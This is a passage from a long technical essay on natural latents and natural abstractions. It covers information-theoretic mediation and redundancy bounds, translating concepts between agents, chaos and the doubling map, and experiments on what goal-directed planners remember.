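- *Mediation*: the parts are conditionally independent given Λ.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

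One example is a gas at equilibrium, where the parts are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. A cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, and their speeds alone determine the temperature to within about a twentieth of a degree. An observer can therefore work out the temperature from either chunk. Once the observer knows it, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in the other, because of all the collisions in between. So the temperature is approximately a natural latent.

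The two conditions are hard to satisfy together. A complete list of the molecules in the tank satisfies mediation, but nobody could recover it from one chunk. The fact that the gas is above 20 °C is easy to recover from either chunk, unless the temperature is very close to 20 °C. But it fails mediation, because someone who knew only that fact could still learn more about the second chunk by measuring the temperature of the first.

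The main theorem is that any variable M that satisfies mediation determines any variable R that satisfies redundancy. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* has a helpful picture for this, in which M is the only pipe between X₁ and X₂, so anything present at both ends must have gone through it. The exact case has a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone knows M but is still unsure about R.
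2. Seeing X₁ would tell them R.
3. Since R is also a function of X₂, learning R would change what they should expect X₂ to be.
4. So X₁ would give them new information about X₂ even though they know M, which contradicts mediation.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_med be the information that the parts still share given M, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about R that remains after seeing either part. Then

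H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁) ≤ I(R; X₁ | M) + ε_red,

I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

Together, these give H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams. They draw arrows from M to the parts X₁ and X₂, attach a copy of R to each part, and then delete the parts. Each copy adds ε_red to the bound.

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so ε_med is 0. The median is roughly redundant, because both batches will probably have the same one. Given all the flips in the second batch, the median of the first has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. Nearly all of this comes from coins within about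 0.03 of fair, which make up 6 per cent of the possibilities and leave up to one bit of uncertainty each. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the bound can be cut to 0.058 bits.

The median isn't a natural latent. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips were heads, Carol should expect about 900 heads in the second batch, and "mostly heads" leaves that out. The bias comes closer, but only after rounding. When the bias is near a half, 1,000 flips give an estimate accurate to about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimates from two batches will often differ when rounded to the nearest per cent. If Carol rounds more coarsely, the estimates will usually match, but the rounded figure will omit some of what one batch shows about the other.

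### Translating between two agents

If Λ is a natural latent, every variable that satisfies mediation determines Λ, and Λ determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. Λ is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest piece of redundant information. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they differ only in how their values are labeled.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent that makes X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent, but Bob's latent is otherwise almost unrestricted. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

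One half of this follows directly from the main theorem, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the other half, Bob could use X₁ as his latent. It makes the parts independent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which gives both parts of the redundancy condition.

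By the same trick, Bob's latent could be the position and velocity of every molecule in the left-hand chunk. The temperature is a function of that latent, but so are countless quantities that nobody has ever wanted, and Bob might never calculate the temperature or have a word for it. The theorem guarantees only that a translation from his concepts to Alice's exists. To conclude that Bob *uses* the concept of temperature, we need a further reason for him to keep his latent small.

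Wentworth and Lorell suggest two such reasons, though they say this wasn't their paper's main focus. A system that has to predict some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to store the smallest mediator. A system whose conclusions have to survive the loss of any one input should tend to track what is redundant. Both reasons are plausible, but they depend on what the system needs to do. An agent with no interest in the right-hand chunk doesn't need to predict it, so it has no use for a variable that connects the two chunks. The definition of a natural latent doesn't mention goals, but goals can influence which parts of the world an agent tries to predict, and the theorem takes those parts as given.

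The agents also have to agree on their predictions. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objected that real agents hardly ever see the same data. If X learns from one spreadsheet and Y from another that only partly overlaps it, Y may have no variable for something X wants to communicate. Wentworth agreed that the model was oversimplified in this way. Even small disagreements can matter, since two sets of predictions can be very close and still have quite different natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell call this the tiny mixtures problem. In principle, the agents could settle such a disagreement by experiment.

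### Who chooses the parts?

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already objected in their 2023 review that all of Wentworth's definitions depend on a choice of variables. They gave the example of two particles on a line that are either both on the positive side or both on the negative side, so you can tell from one particle's position which side the other is on.

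To put numbers on it, suppose the particles are both near +10 or both near −10, with equal probability, and each has its own random error of about 1, following a bell curve. Which side they are on is one bit, and an observer can get it from either particle. Physicists often describe two particles in another way, by their centre of mass and the distance between them:

C = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and D = X₁ − X₂.

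C is near +10 or −10, depending on the side, while D is near 0 either way. C and D are independent, so the bit that was redundant is now only in C. The particles and everyone's predictions about them haven't changed. One can also create redundancy where there was none by listing the same variable twice.

Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics very strongly favors one way of dividing up the world. He wrote that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches of spacetime that aren't near each other, and that an evolving animal's senses wouldn't normally deliver such mixtures. People can still describe the inside of each patch however they like, because relabelling what is in X₁ doesn't affect what an observer can work out from it.

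Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He thought it seemed perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, although this description mixes all the particles together. He also pointed out that a change of variables can be local at every step without being local overall. If one step mixes patches 1 and 2, the next mixes 2 and 3, and so on, the result can involve every patch.

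The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out in the discussion that researchers in quantum mechanics have met the same problem. Wojciech Zurek, Riedel's adviser, developed *quantum Darwinism* to explain why observers agree about some properties of quantum systems. Light bouncing off a chair records the chair's position in an enormous number of photons, so many people can each catch a few and agree on where the chair is. The chair's more delicate quantum properties leave no such records. Riedel uses this kind of redundancy to define the branches of the quantum wavefunction, which also requires choosing how to divide the system into parts. Riedel and several others divide it into regions of space. The branches must stay the same under transformations within any one region, but may change under transformations that mix regions.

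That is almost exactly Wentworth's position, which is good evidence that he didn't invent the preference for spatial parts to save his theory. It resolves the two-particle example if the particles are far apart, but it doesn't determine how big the parts should be. A single molecule carries hardly any information about the temperature of a gas, so the temperature is redundant in the sense the theorem requires only when each part contains many molecules.

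Regions of space also don't help much in defining categories such as pencils. A commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* noted that when Wentworth says many variables contain information about pencils, each variable is already a pencil. So somebody has picked out the pencils before the mathematics starts. Another commenter mentioned "it is nighttime" and "illegal", which are useful ideas but don't have a location the way a gear does. A reader of the 2023 review raised the number three. There were three things on her floor, a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water, but nobody could discover the number three by examining the rug alone.

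Riedel also described a criterion for picking out variables that uses prediction instead of redundancy and doesn't mention a goal either. The density, pressure and velocity of a fluid are enough to predict their own future values, whereas most sets of variables leave out something that will soon affect them. Jenner recalled Wentworth saying that he was deliberately doing something different.

### When no natural latent exists

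Even when everyone agrees on the parts, a natural latent may not exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the parts are independent given that shared value. For example, if each part is a string of 20 random bits, and the two strings have the same first ten bits but are otherwise unrelated, those ten bits are an exact natural latent.

Now suppose each part is a single fair bit, and the two match nine times out of ten. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), consider two simple candidates that exist for any pair of variables. One is a constant, which can be recovered from either part but explains nothing, so its mediation error is all the information the bits share, or 0.53 bits. The other is a copy of X₁, which satisfies mediation but has 0.47 bits of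 uncertainty given X₂. Both errors are about half a bit, which is large when each part holds only one bit. The theory therefore provides no good concept for what the two bits have in common, even though they are clearly related.

In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* for a proof that a largest redundant variable always exists, at least approximately.

Another of their conjectures concerns a looser kind of natural latent, which they call *stochastic*. Suppose that in cold weather your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples. If you know the temperature, the mirror gives you no further information about your skin. If you have seen the mirror, your skin gives you hardly any further information about the temperature. But you still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature fails the redundancy condition. The conjecture is that whenever a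 stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one also exists, with errors at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. In this example, the strict latent would be whether the temperature is low enough to fog the mirror, provided that goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

This would be useful because stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but the strict kind gives a cleaner guarantee of translation. To find a stochastic latent, one only has to find three variables, each of which makes the other two independent.

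Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through it and found that one step, which used resampling to construct a new latent, could increase the errors without limit. This flaw was fatal to the proof, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the result. The theorems about mediators and translation in their September paper don't depend on it. Harwood and Gillen then looked for counterexamples by computer. For pairs of bits, the best strict latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They couldn't prove this in general, but guessed that an automated theorem prover might manage it within a year or two.

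The proof took about seven months. Lorell obtained it in August 2026, after roughly a month of working with AI models, and the checking program Lean verified it. It shows that the strict errors are at most 1,771 times the stochastic ones, for any two variables with finitely many values. Others soon reduced this multiple to 96 and extended the result to more than two parts. They also found that the multiple can't be lower than about 1.95. If the stochastic errors add up to a thousandth of a bit, a multiple of 1,771 would allow strict errors of nearly 1.8 bits, which for two coin tosses is worse than using a constant. With a multiple of 96, the limit is about a tenth of a bit.

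*Condensation* (Abram Demski, 2025) introduces a related theory by Sam Eisenstat about how to organise a description of the world into concepts, and when two agents will organise it in the same way. Classical information theory deals with encoding everything, whereas condensation is more like arranging a library so that a reader can find the few books a situation calls for. Condensation therefore takes relevance into account, which natural latents do not, but both start from a given list of variables.

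### All cats, one cat and a mouse

Where natural latents exist, there may be far too many of them. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* argued that agents in the real world end up with a "fractal of latents" and need to ignore the vast majority. Most species of microbe, for example, are so obscure that hardly anyone should spend any effort on them. In the commenter's view, natural latents provide no way to pick out what matters.

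Wentworth answered that some latents are natural over much larger regions of spacetime than others. The features cats share are present wherever there are cats, which is much of the Earth's surface. One particular cat's genome is present in all of that cat's cells but nowhere else. An agent is therefore much less likely to need the genome, unless it has strong reason to expect to be near that cat often. So he proposed presuming that more widely distributed latents are more likely to be relevant, unless information about a particular agent indicates otherwise.

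Counting copies would have given a different answer. One cat has hundreds of billions of cells containing its genome, while there are probably fewer than a billion cats, so by that count the single genome is the more redundant of the two. Wentworth's proposal therefore adds something to the definition of a natural latent, which treats widespread and concentrated latents alike.

The presumption makes sense for an agent in an unknown place. A short guidebook for a stranger arriving at a random point on Earth should cover cats in general before anyone's pet. But real agents aren't at random places, and a vet treating a cat's inherited disease needs that cat's genome. The commenter instead suggested that the features common to all cats aren't even the most important thing about cats, and that cats' combined effect on wildlife might matter more.

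The commenter also gave the example of a mouse that has to find cheese and avoid cats without being distracted by dust. The mouse has to avoid every cat, including the first, so it can't wait to learn from many examples what cats have in common. Dust is a difficult case for Wentworth's proposal. It covers more of the Earth than cats do, and the mouse meets it constantly, so neither the general presumption nor the exception for things nearby gives the mouse a reason to ignore it. The mouse can ignore dust because dust makes almost no difference to whether the mouse finds food or gets eaten. A dust mite, which eats flakes of skin in the dust, would have to pay attention to it.

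## 2024: Goals about one particle, and small details with large effects

A goal about one molecule in a tank of gas is a hard case for the argument from distance, because the outcome is far away but concerns a tiny detail. Martín Soto raised this case with Wentworth in a conversation that Soto published on LessWrong on 12 February 2024. He suggested that people find pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns and are large-scale patterns themselves. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for pressure.

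Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would be the right summary even then. They contain nearly everything that an observation of the gas now reveals about its state much later, and the particle's later position is part of that state. If X is the gas now, F(X) is the three quantities and Y is the later state, then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | F(X)) implies P(g(Y) | X) = P(g(Y) | F(X)),

where g(Y) can be any part of Y. He allowed one exception. If the agent cares only about the tenth binary digit of the particle's position, it can't do better than guess, so it doesn't need any summary.

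Soto wasn't convinced, with good reason. A summary can be sufficient for a goal even if nothing in it is useful. In a well-mixed tank, a particular molecule has a one-half chance of being in the left half tomorrow, whatever the temperature and pressure. Wentworth's exception therefore covers the first digit of the molecule's position as well as the tenth. Soto called sorting the gas's states by pressure and sorting them by the molecule's position orthogonal, because neither gives any information about the other.

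Pressure becomes useful again if the agent can act. It may have no way to grab one molecule, but it can use a piston to push all the gas into the left half of the tank and hold it there. To do this, it needs to know how hard the gas will push back. If the gas starts at atmospheric pressure and returns to its original temperature, its pressure doubles. A piston with an area of 0.1 square metres and ordinary air behind it then has to resist a net force of about 10,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a tonne. An agent that cares about one molecule would therefore need the concept of pressure, just as an engineer who has never thought about molecules would.

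Wentworth takes a similar position in his replies to Alfred Harwood's essay *Abstractions are not Natural*. Harwood asked whether an agent that wanted particular atoms in particular places would still use natural abstractions as a means. Wentworth said it would, because they need far less computing power or data. The agent could in principle simulate every atom, but this might take exponentially more.

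### What an observer can distinguish

Wentworth also answered Soto that an agent can't freely choose which differences between states to track. Its measurements have limited precision, so they can't distinguish most states of the gas, and the agent can only choose what further information to discard. Because the gas is chaotic, the agent would need extremely precise measurements to predict the particle's later position any better than the three quantities allow.

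In *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, posted in January 2024, Thomas Kwa asked how quickly a small uncertainty about a gas grows into a large one. He imagined a one-metre cube containing a mole of argon and a forecaster who knows the position and velocity of every atom, except that one atom's position is uncertain by an ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre. Kwa thought the forecaster could not tell, with more than 51 per cent confidence, which half of the box would contain more atoms 20 seconds later, because each atom would have collided millions of times. Another user, habryka, expected the forecaster to be right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, because something about so many atoms ought to stay predictable. A commenter pointed out that standing sound waves can last for several seconds, which would be impossible if chaos destroyed all structure at once.

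A rough calculation gives an answer between these two. The slight imbalance between the halves moves back and forth as a sound wave. Given argon's viscosity and heat conduction, and walls that absorb nothing, the longest wave loses only about an eighth of its height in 20 seconds. The forecaster can work out the wave's future from the starting state, but not the random pushes that later collisions add. After 20 seconds they would pick the correct half nearly four times in five, but after an hour they would do no better than chance. Pressure, volume and temperature are therefore a complete summary only after the waves have died down.

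Soto accepted that measurements set the limit, and concluded that observers with different senses may have different natural summaries. A summary is natural for an observer if it keeps nearly all the predictive information in the distinctions that the observer's senses can make. If an agent's goal depends on something its senses give no information about, the agent can't pursue that goal effectively. Soto thought evolution would rarely produce such an agent, because its machinery for pursuing the goal would be useless. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

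In the 2020 version of the argument, noise in the outside world blurred everything about a system except its summary, so all distant agents were in the same position. In Soto's version, some of the blurring happens in the observer. Harwood gives the example of two systems that have the same goals and watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to develop a concept of blue.

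Goals can also matter here, because they influence which instruments an agent acquires. A birdwatcher and an astronomer may start with equally good eyes, but the birdwatcher buys binoculars and the astronomer buys a spectrograph.

### Learning a concept when it is needed

Soto asked why Wentworth wasn't more worried about this. Wentworth hoped to find the part of an AI system that searches for plans and redirect it towards a goal people had chosen, which would require understanding the system's concepts. If training had given the system a goal about some obscure arrangement of molecules, its concepts might have changed to suit that goal.

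Wentworth answered with an idea from the Gooder Regulator Theorem, in which an agent has to store information before it knows its task. He compared this to a game whose players learn how to win only near the end, and until then do best to gather resources and information and build tools with many uses. He argued that goals of this kind favour general intelligence, including the ability to learn new concepts on the spot. He thought humans have this ability, so a person could learn almost any natural abstraction by paying attention to it. He expected the AI systems that matter most to have it too, and to already know most general facts about humans, though not facts about each individual.

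Soto restated the idea in terms of senses. People can't see infrared light, but they can build a thermal camera. As agents build more instruments, they can make more distinctions, and agents that started with different senses become more alike. If someone's survival ever depended on the position of an electron, other people would have a reason to learn to track electrons. Wentworth agreed again. Soto found the idea plausible but wanted quantitative arguments for it.

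One commenter replied that this covers only the concepts agents need as a means to something else. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. An agent with a strange final goal would need concepts beyond the shared ones to describe it. The commenter doubted that anybody except a religious Jew would naturally come up with the concept of a kosher animal. A caterer needs it too, but only because some customers care about it.

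A further objection was that learning about the world is easier than learning another agent's concepts. Anyone can count a postage stamp's perforations, but a person who didn't know what collectors look for would probably never think to do it. There are an enormous number of possible goals, and an unfamiliar concept may depend on a series of simpler ones that also have to be learned. On this view the gas is a misleading example, because it has only one good summary and its particles are all identical. Most situations contain far more natural abstractions than any agent can learn, so agents learn the few that are useful to them. Two agents that could acquire the same intermediate goals will therefore learn the same concepts only if they actually acquire those goals.

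This objection doesn't challenge Wentworth's claim that people could understand an alien concept if somebody pointed it out. But the fourth step of his original reply is about the summary that agents need and use, and agents don't necessarily use every concept they could understand. Most botanists and carpenters, for example, never learn what the other group knows about oak, although they could.

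### Whether reach can replace goals

The commenter aysja hoped to explain, without mentioning observers, why some concepts are natural. Such an explanation would have to rule out concepts like Daniel Dennett's example of the centre of America, defined as the point that divides the population in half. Hardly anything depends on where that point is, whereas a great deal depends on pressure. aysja suspected that natural concepts pick out the parts of the world that have "surprisingly much reach".

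Soto thought this was circular. Pressure has reach if it affects many other variables, but someone has to choose which variables to count. He develops the point in *Why does generalization work?*, posted later that month. Pressure helps predict whether a human can survive in a room, but that matters only to those who already care about human survival. Soto argues that people can track pressure, and that it can kill them, because pressure and people are similar kinds of pattern. The exact position of an electron is hard for people to track for the same reason that it is very unlikely to hurt them. A creature made of some other kind of pattern might find plenty of order in a universe that looks random to humans.

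Counting *all* the variables doesn't help, because there are too many. Four coins have 16 possible states, which can be divided into two groups of eight in 6,435 ways. One division is by whether the first coin is heads. Another puts eight unrelated states in one group and the rest in the other. If all 16 states are equally likely, each division gives some information about exactly 3,985 of the 6,435, including itself, and none about the other 2,450. By this count, the first coin has no more reach than an arbitrary division.

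Physics can break the tie. Suppose that at each step every coin has a 10 per cent chance of turning over, independently of the others. The first coin's state then gives 0.53 bits of information about its next state. The parity of the heads (whether their total number is odd or even) gives only 0.12 bits about the next parity, because turning over any one coin changes it. The first coin's state is better preserved because the disturbances act on each coin separately, which doesn't depend on anyone's goals.

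But this measures how long a variable lasts, not how much it matters. A scratch on a rock at the bottom of the sea may last for a million years without affecting anybody. Soto's objection therefore still applies to the inference that a variable matters because it lasts. He nevertheless expected different minds to converge a good deal in practice, and he thought that experiments on many different agents should measure how much.

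### A digit that works its way forward

Chaos separates these two properties in another way, because a detail can have large effects far away and still be useless for prediction. A standard example is the *doubling map*,

x → 2x mod 1,

which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the first digit then disappears. For example, 0.1011 becomes 0.011.

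Suppose someone measures the starting number to ten binary digits and gets 0.1011001110. The table shows what they can say about the number later.

| Steps | Digits they still know | Width of the range it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1011001110 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.01110 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | none | 1 |

After ten steps, the leading digit is the original eleventh digit, which nobody measured. It determines whether the number is above or below one half. The ten measured digits have dropped out and can't affect anything later. Predicting the leading digit after 100 steps would have required measuring 101 digits at the start, which means an accuracy of about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

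In *Information Flow through a Chaotic Channel*, Metzler, Bar-Yam and Kardar treat a chaotic system as a way to send a message. A sender sets the system's starting state as precisely as possible, and a receiver later measures the state with the same precision. If they can distinguish r values, they can expect chaos to destroy the whole message after a number of steps proportional to log r. For the doubling map with 1,024 values, this takes exactly ten steps. Working backwards is equally hard, because someone who sees the number after one step of the map can't tell whether it started in the lower or upper half of the range.

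Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the second step of Wentworth's reply, that a system affects distant things only through what every stage passes on faithfully. Every stage passes on the eleventh digit faithfully, first as the tenth digit, then as the ninth, and so on. The Telephone Theorem allows the function that picks out the surviving information to change from layer to layer. But the argument also assumed that the surviving information would be coarse, like the temperature of a gas, and in the doubling map the coarse information disappears first.

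A defender can reply that real systems are noisy. Suppose each doubling also adds a random error of about a millionth. Twenty doublings make such an error as large as the whole range, so after about twenty steps, even someone who knew every digit of the starting number could predict almost nothing about the leading digit. A different starting number would still have led to a different result, but nobody could have predicted which one. This is a good reason to ignore such effects when predicting the distant future. It doesn't apply after ten steps, when anyone who can read the eleventh digit of the starting number can still use it to predict the leading digit.

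Uncertainty in a chaotic physical system can grow much faster than by doubling. Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. Twelve bounces are enough to turn an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a bumper. Professional players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers.

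Wentworth argues in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* that this kind of sensitivity is normal. Suppose an observer knows a function chosen at random from all those that turn a million input bits into one output bit, and knows all but 50 of the input bits. The 50 unknown bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, about half of which give an output of 1, so the observer has only around 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits of information about the output. Functions that tolerate missing inputs, such as majority votes, are rare. Wentworth suggests that natural concepts depend on them, because an observer of a large system nearly always lacks some information.

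### Passwords, viruses and mutations

Sensitivity matters less if someone can find out the missing detail. paulom's LessWrong post imagines a safe that has a five-bit password and explodes if anyone enters the wrong one. The result depends on every bit, as in a chaotic system, but the password doesn't change while its owner walks to the safe.

Suppose an agent can see the password but has limited memory. Opening the safe is worth 1, leaving it alone is worth 0, and the explosion is too bad to risk. With one bit of memory, the agent can record whether the password is 00000 and open the safe one time in 32. With four bits, it can recognise 15 of the passwords and use the remaining memory state for "some other password", which lets it open the safe 47 per cent of the time. With five bits, it always succeeds, so the fifth bit adds more value than the first four combined. The agent needs all five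 bits whether it wants the jewels or the letters, but needs none if it wants the safe left alone.

A commenter on *Optimization at a Distance* pointed out that a virus a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across can make a host cancel a party, while the air molecules that bump into the host's hair have no such effect. Wentworth conceded that physical size isn't a perfect guide to whether an interaction matters.

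Similarly, a change of one letter in the gene for haemoglobin, inherited from both parents, can cause sickle-cell disease. One reader of an earlier essay on chaos observed that noise doesn't wipe out the effects of genes, because the body keeps making digital copies of them. A laboratory can read the letter before the disease appears, so this microscopic detail is both influential and usable.

### Waiting for the detail to grow

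Wentworth could answer that such details become natural abstractions once something has amplified them. A mutation in a fertilised egg is at first in only one cell. About 45 doublings would produce 35 trillion cells, roughly as many as an adult has, and a doctor could then find the mutation in any drop of blood. On this account, the theory doesn't need to cover the mutation while it is in only one place.

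This answer works for someone who only wants to know what happened. But someone who wants to change the outcome would much rather correct the mutation in one cell than in trillions. The mutation is easiest to correct while it is least redundant, so the answer leaves out the time when an agent with a far-reaching goal has the most reason to care about it.

The answer works better for viruses. A single particle might start an outbreak, but health officials don't try to find it. They use vaccination and ventilation, which work about equally well whichever particle arrives. If a coarse method of control exists, an agent can ignore details that will later have large effects. For a safe with a password, explosives may be the only such method.

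Amplification also doesn't always leave copies. In the doubling map, the eleventh digit becomes the leading digit after ten steps, and one step later it is gone. In *Chaos Forgets and Remembers* (2013), James, Burke and Crutchfield divide the new information that appears at each step of a chaotic process into two parts:

h = r + b.

Here h is the new information per step. Its *ephemeral* part, r, is unrelated to anything the process does later, while its *bound* part, b, helps predict what comes next. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) uses the same division. If an observer sees only the leading digit of the doubling map, each step provides one new bit, which is entirely ephemeral because the leading digits are as independent as coin tosses. A mutation, by contrast, is mostly bound information because later generations of cells inherit it. Making a detail large and making it redundant are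 therefore separate processes, and only the second produces the kind of information natural latents require.

### Keeping what would otherwise disappear

Some information is never lost over time but can't be recovered if even one part of the system is hidden. A commenter on Wentworth's essay about insensitive functions described a row of coins in which the laws of physics turn over an even number of coins at each step. Whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes. Like the energy of a gas, this information is conserved, so it passes through every layer of a chain without loss. But if the coins start out random, an observer who sees all but one of them cannot tell whether the number of heads is odd or even. The information is redundant across the layers but not across the coins, so it doesn't qualify as a natural latent.

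Anyone who sees the whole row once can change this by writing "odd" on a hundred cards and handing them out. The fact is then easy to find, even for people who never see the coins. If one coin later rolls under a cupboard, anyone with a card can work out which way up it is by looking at the other coins. The laws governing the coins haven't changed, and the fact is redundant only because somebody cared enough to write it down.

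Metzler and colleagues point out that people usually send messages into the future in this way, by setting the state of an object such as a sheet of paper or a hard disk, and that they choose materials that change slowly and withstand disturbances. Metzler and colleagues use the *logistic map*, x → ax(1 − x), to show what else a good material needs. If a is below 3, almost every starting value converges to the same value, so no message survives. If a is 4, chaos destroys the message. At a = 3.54, the system settles into a repeating cycle of four values. A receiver who knows exactly when the sender started it can use its place in the cycle to recover up to two bits, however long they wait. A good record therefore needs several stable states, like a switch that stays where it is set.

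One reader objected that the Telephone Theorem overlooks this sort of repair. Someone who doesn't catch a remark can ask the speaker a month later to repeat it. A person can have an insight, forget it, have it again and then write a book. In such cases, information seems to disappear from some of the layers and come back.

The objection doesn't refute the theorem, because each layer includes everything that exists at that moment. The listener doesn't know what the speaker said, but the speaker still remembers it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and few biologists paid attention until 1900, but libraries held copies of his paper the whole time, and pea plants continued to follow the laws. However, the theorem doesn't specify where in a layer a fact is or how much work it would take to find. People's goals strongly affect both.

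Recording a fact about the past doesn't make the future predictable. If somebody measured a gas molecule's position at noon and printed it in a newspaper, anyone could look up that position the next day, but they would still have no idea where the molecule was by then. An agent that wants the molecule in a certain place tomorrow has to trap it, or keep measuring and correcting its position.

Chaos may even help an agent that can do this. Suppose the agent can read the first ten digits of the number in the doubling map and set the eleventh, which changes the number by less than a two-thousandth. By doing this at every step, it can choose the leading digit ten steps ahead, and so write any message it likes. Engineers have used chaotic systems in a similar way to amplify and transmit small signals.

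Harwood suggested a theorem that would help Wentworth's side. Under this theorem, an agent could do better than chance at a goal only if the goal could be expressed in natural abstractions. Something like this may well be true of goals about single molecules in a gas that nobody touches. But an agent can use the piston or the trap to put one molecule where it wants, and a five-bit password opens a safe. The theorem would therefore have to restrict what agents can measure and do, and agents can change both by building better instruments.

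The reply still works well for systems that nobody is looking after, because keeping track of details takes so much storage. Recording the position of every molecule in a mole of gas to 30 binary digits in each direction would take about 5 × 10²⁵ bits, or nearly seven trillion one-terabyte drives. No goal is likely to justify that, so agents of all kinds will keep almost none of this information. They therefore have to choose which few fragile details are worth saving, because physics doesn't determine that.

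A decision to save something can affect people with different goals. Eighteenth-century sea captains logged the wind and weather to help them navigate, and climate researchers now use the same entries to study the past. The two groups share a summary of the weather, as Wentworth would expect. But the researchers have records only from the routes the captains chose for trade and war.

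## Up to 2026: Evidence on what goal-directed systems represent

If the argument from distance is correct, two agents with different nearby goals should represent the same surroundings differently. Their representations should become more alike as their goals move further away.

A maze could test this. Suppose two players start in the same room, which is full of obstacles and has one exit. In one version, each has to reach a different corner of that room, and in the other, each has to reach a different place ten rooms away. The experimenter then asks which obstacles in the first room they remember. Their answers should differ in the first version and largely match in the second, where both players need the same exit. Some mazes should have several exits, since goals at the ends of different chains of rooms can require different information however far away they are. The players would also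 need ample memory, because players short of memory can have reason to keep different facts even when their goals are equally distant.

We know of no direct test of this kind. The large literature on planning in people and animals may contain one, but the closest experiments, described below, all vary something else.

### What people remember about a maze

The best evidence on near goals comes from maze experiments. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked 161 people to move a dot through twelve small mazes on a screen. Each maze had seven obstacles, all visible from the start. After finishing a maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

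The researchers compared these ratings with a model of an efficient planner. The planner chooses a set c of obstacles to think about and plans as if the others weren't there. The value of the set is

U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the resulting plan, U is how well that plan does in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the set. Each step costs 1, so an obstacle is worth including only if leaving it out would cost more than one step, for example by sending the player into a dead end. Participants were generally more aware of the obstacles that the model included.

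To check whether participants had simply noticed whatever was near their route, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best path, and asked 78 people which of two obstacles had been present. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. Another 88 people looked at the same pictures for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and 80 more followed a trail of breadcrumbs along somebody else's route. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for these two groups' answers.

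This is strong evidence that planning affects which details people keep. But the destination changed only when the rest of the maze did, so the experiments don't show whether changing only the destination would change which details people keep. The mazes were also small and nothing in them moved, so no detail could fade before it mattered. Wentworth's argument doesn't cover goals like these, and both he and his critics would expect these results.

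In *Learning what matters*, Shin and Gerstenberg used the same pictures for everyone but varied which feature was relevant. Participants saw light or dark cubes and cylinders and had to predict which ones would turn on a machine. The answer depended on shape for some people and on colour for others. A surprise test then asked which object they had just seen. In a group of 118 people who had completed 16 rounds and hadn't learned the outcome of the last one, wrong answers were more likely to match the object on the feature that mattered. People who had completed only two rounds showed no such bias, and more of them answered correctly. However, all the participants had the same goal of predicting the machine, and their memories differed because the machine followed different rules. The experiment therefore shows that people remember what is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show how changing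 their goal would affect what they remember.

### Telic states

The maze model starts from a given list of obstacles and works out which ones to keep. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose a theory in which even the list of states comes from the agent's goal. An *experience* is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions belong to the same *telic state* (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) if the agent is indifferent between them. In symbols,

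S_g = Δ(H)/∼_g,

where Δ(H) is the set of all such distributions and ∼_g means "equally good for goal g".

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, describe someone who can walk to a park by six routes. If the walker only wants to get there, all six routes belong to one telic state. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into two telic states, one for those that pass a café and one for those that don't.

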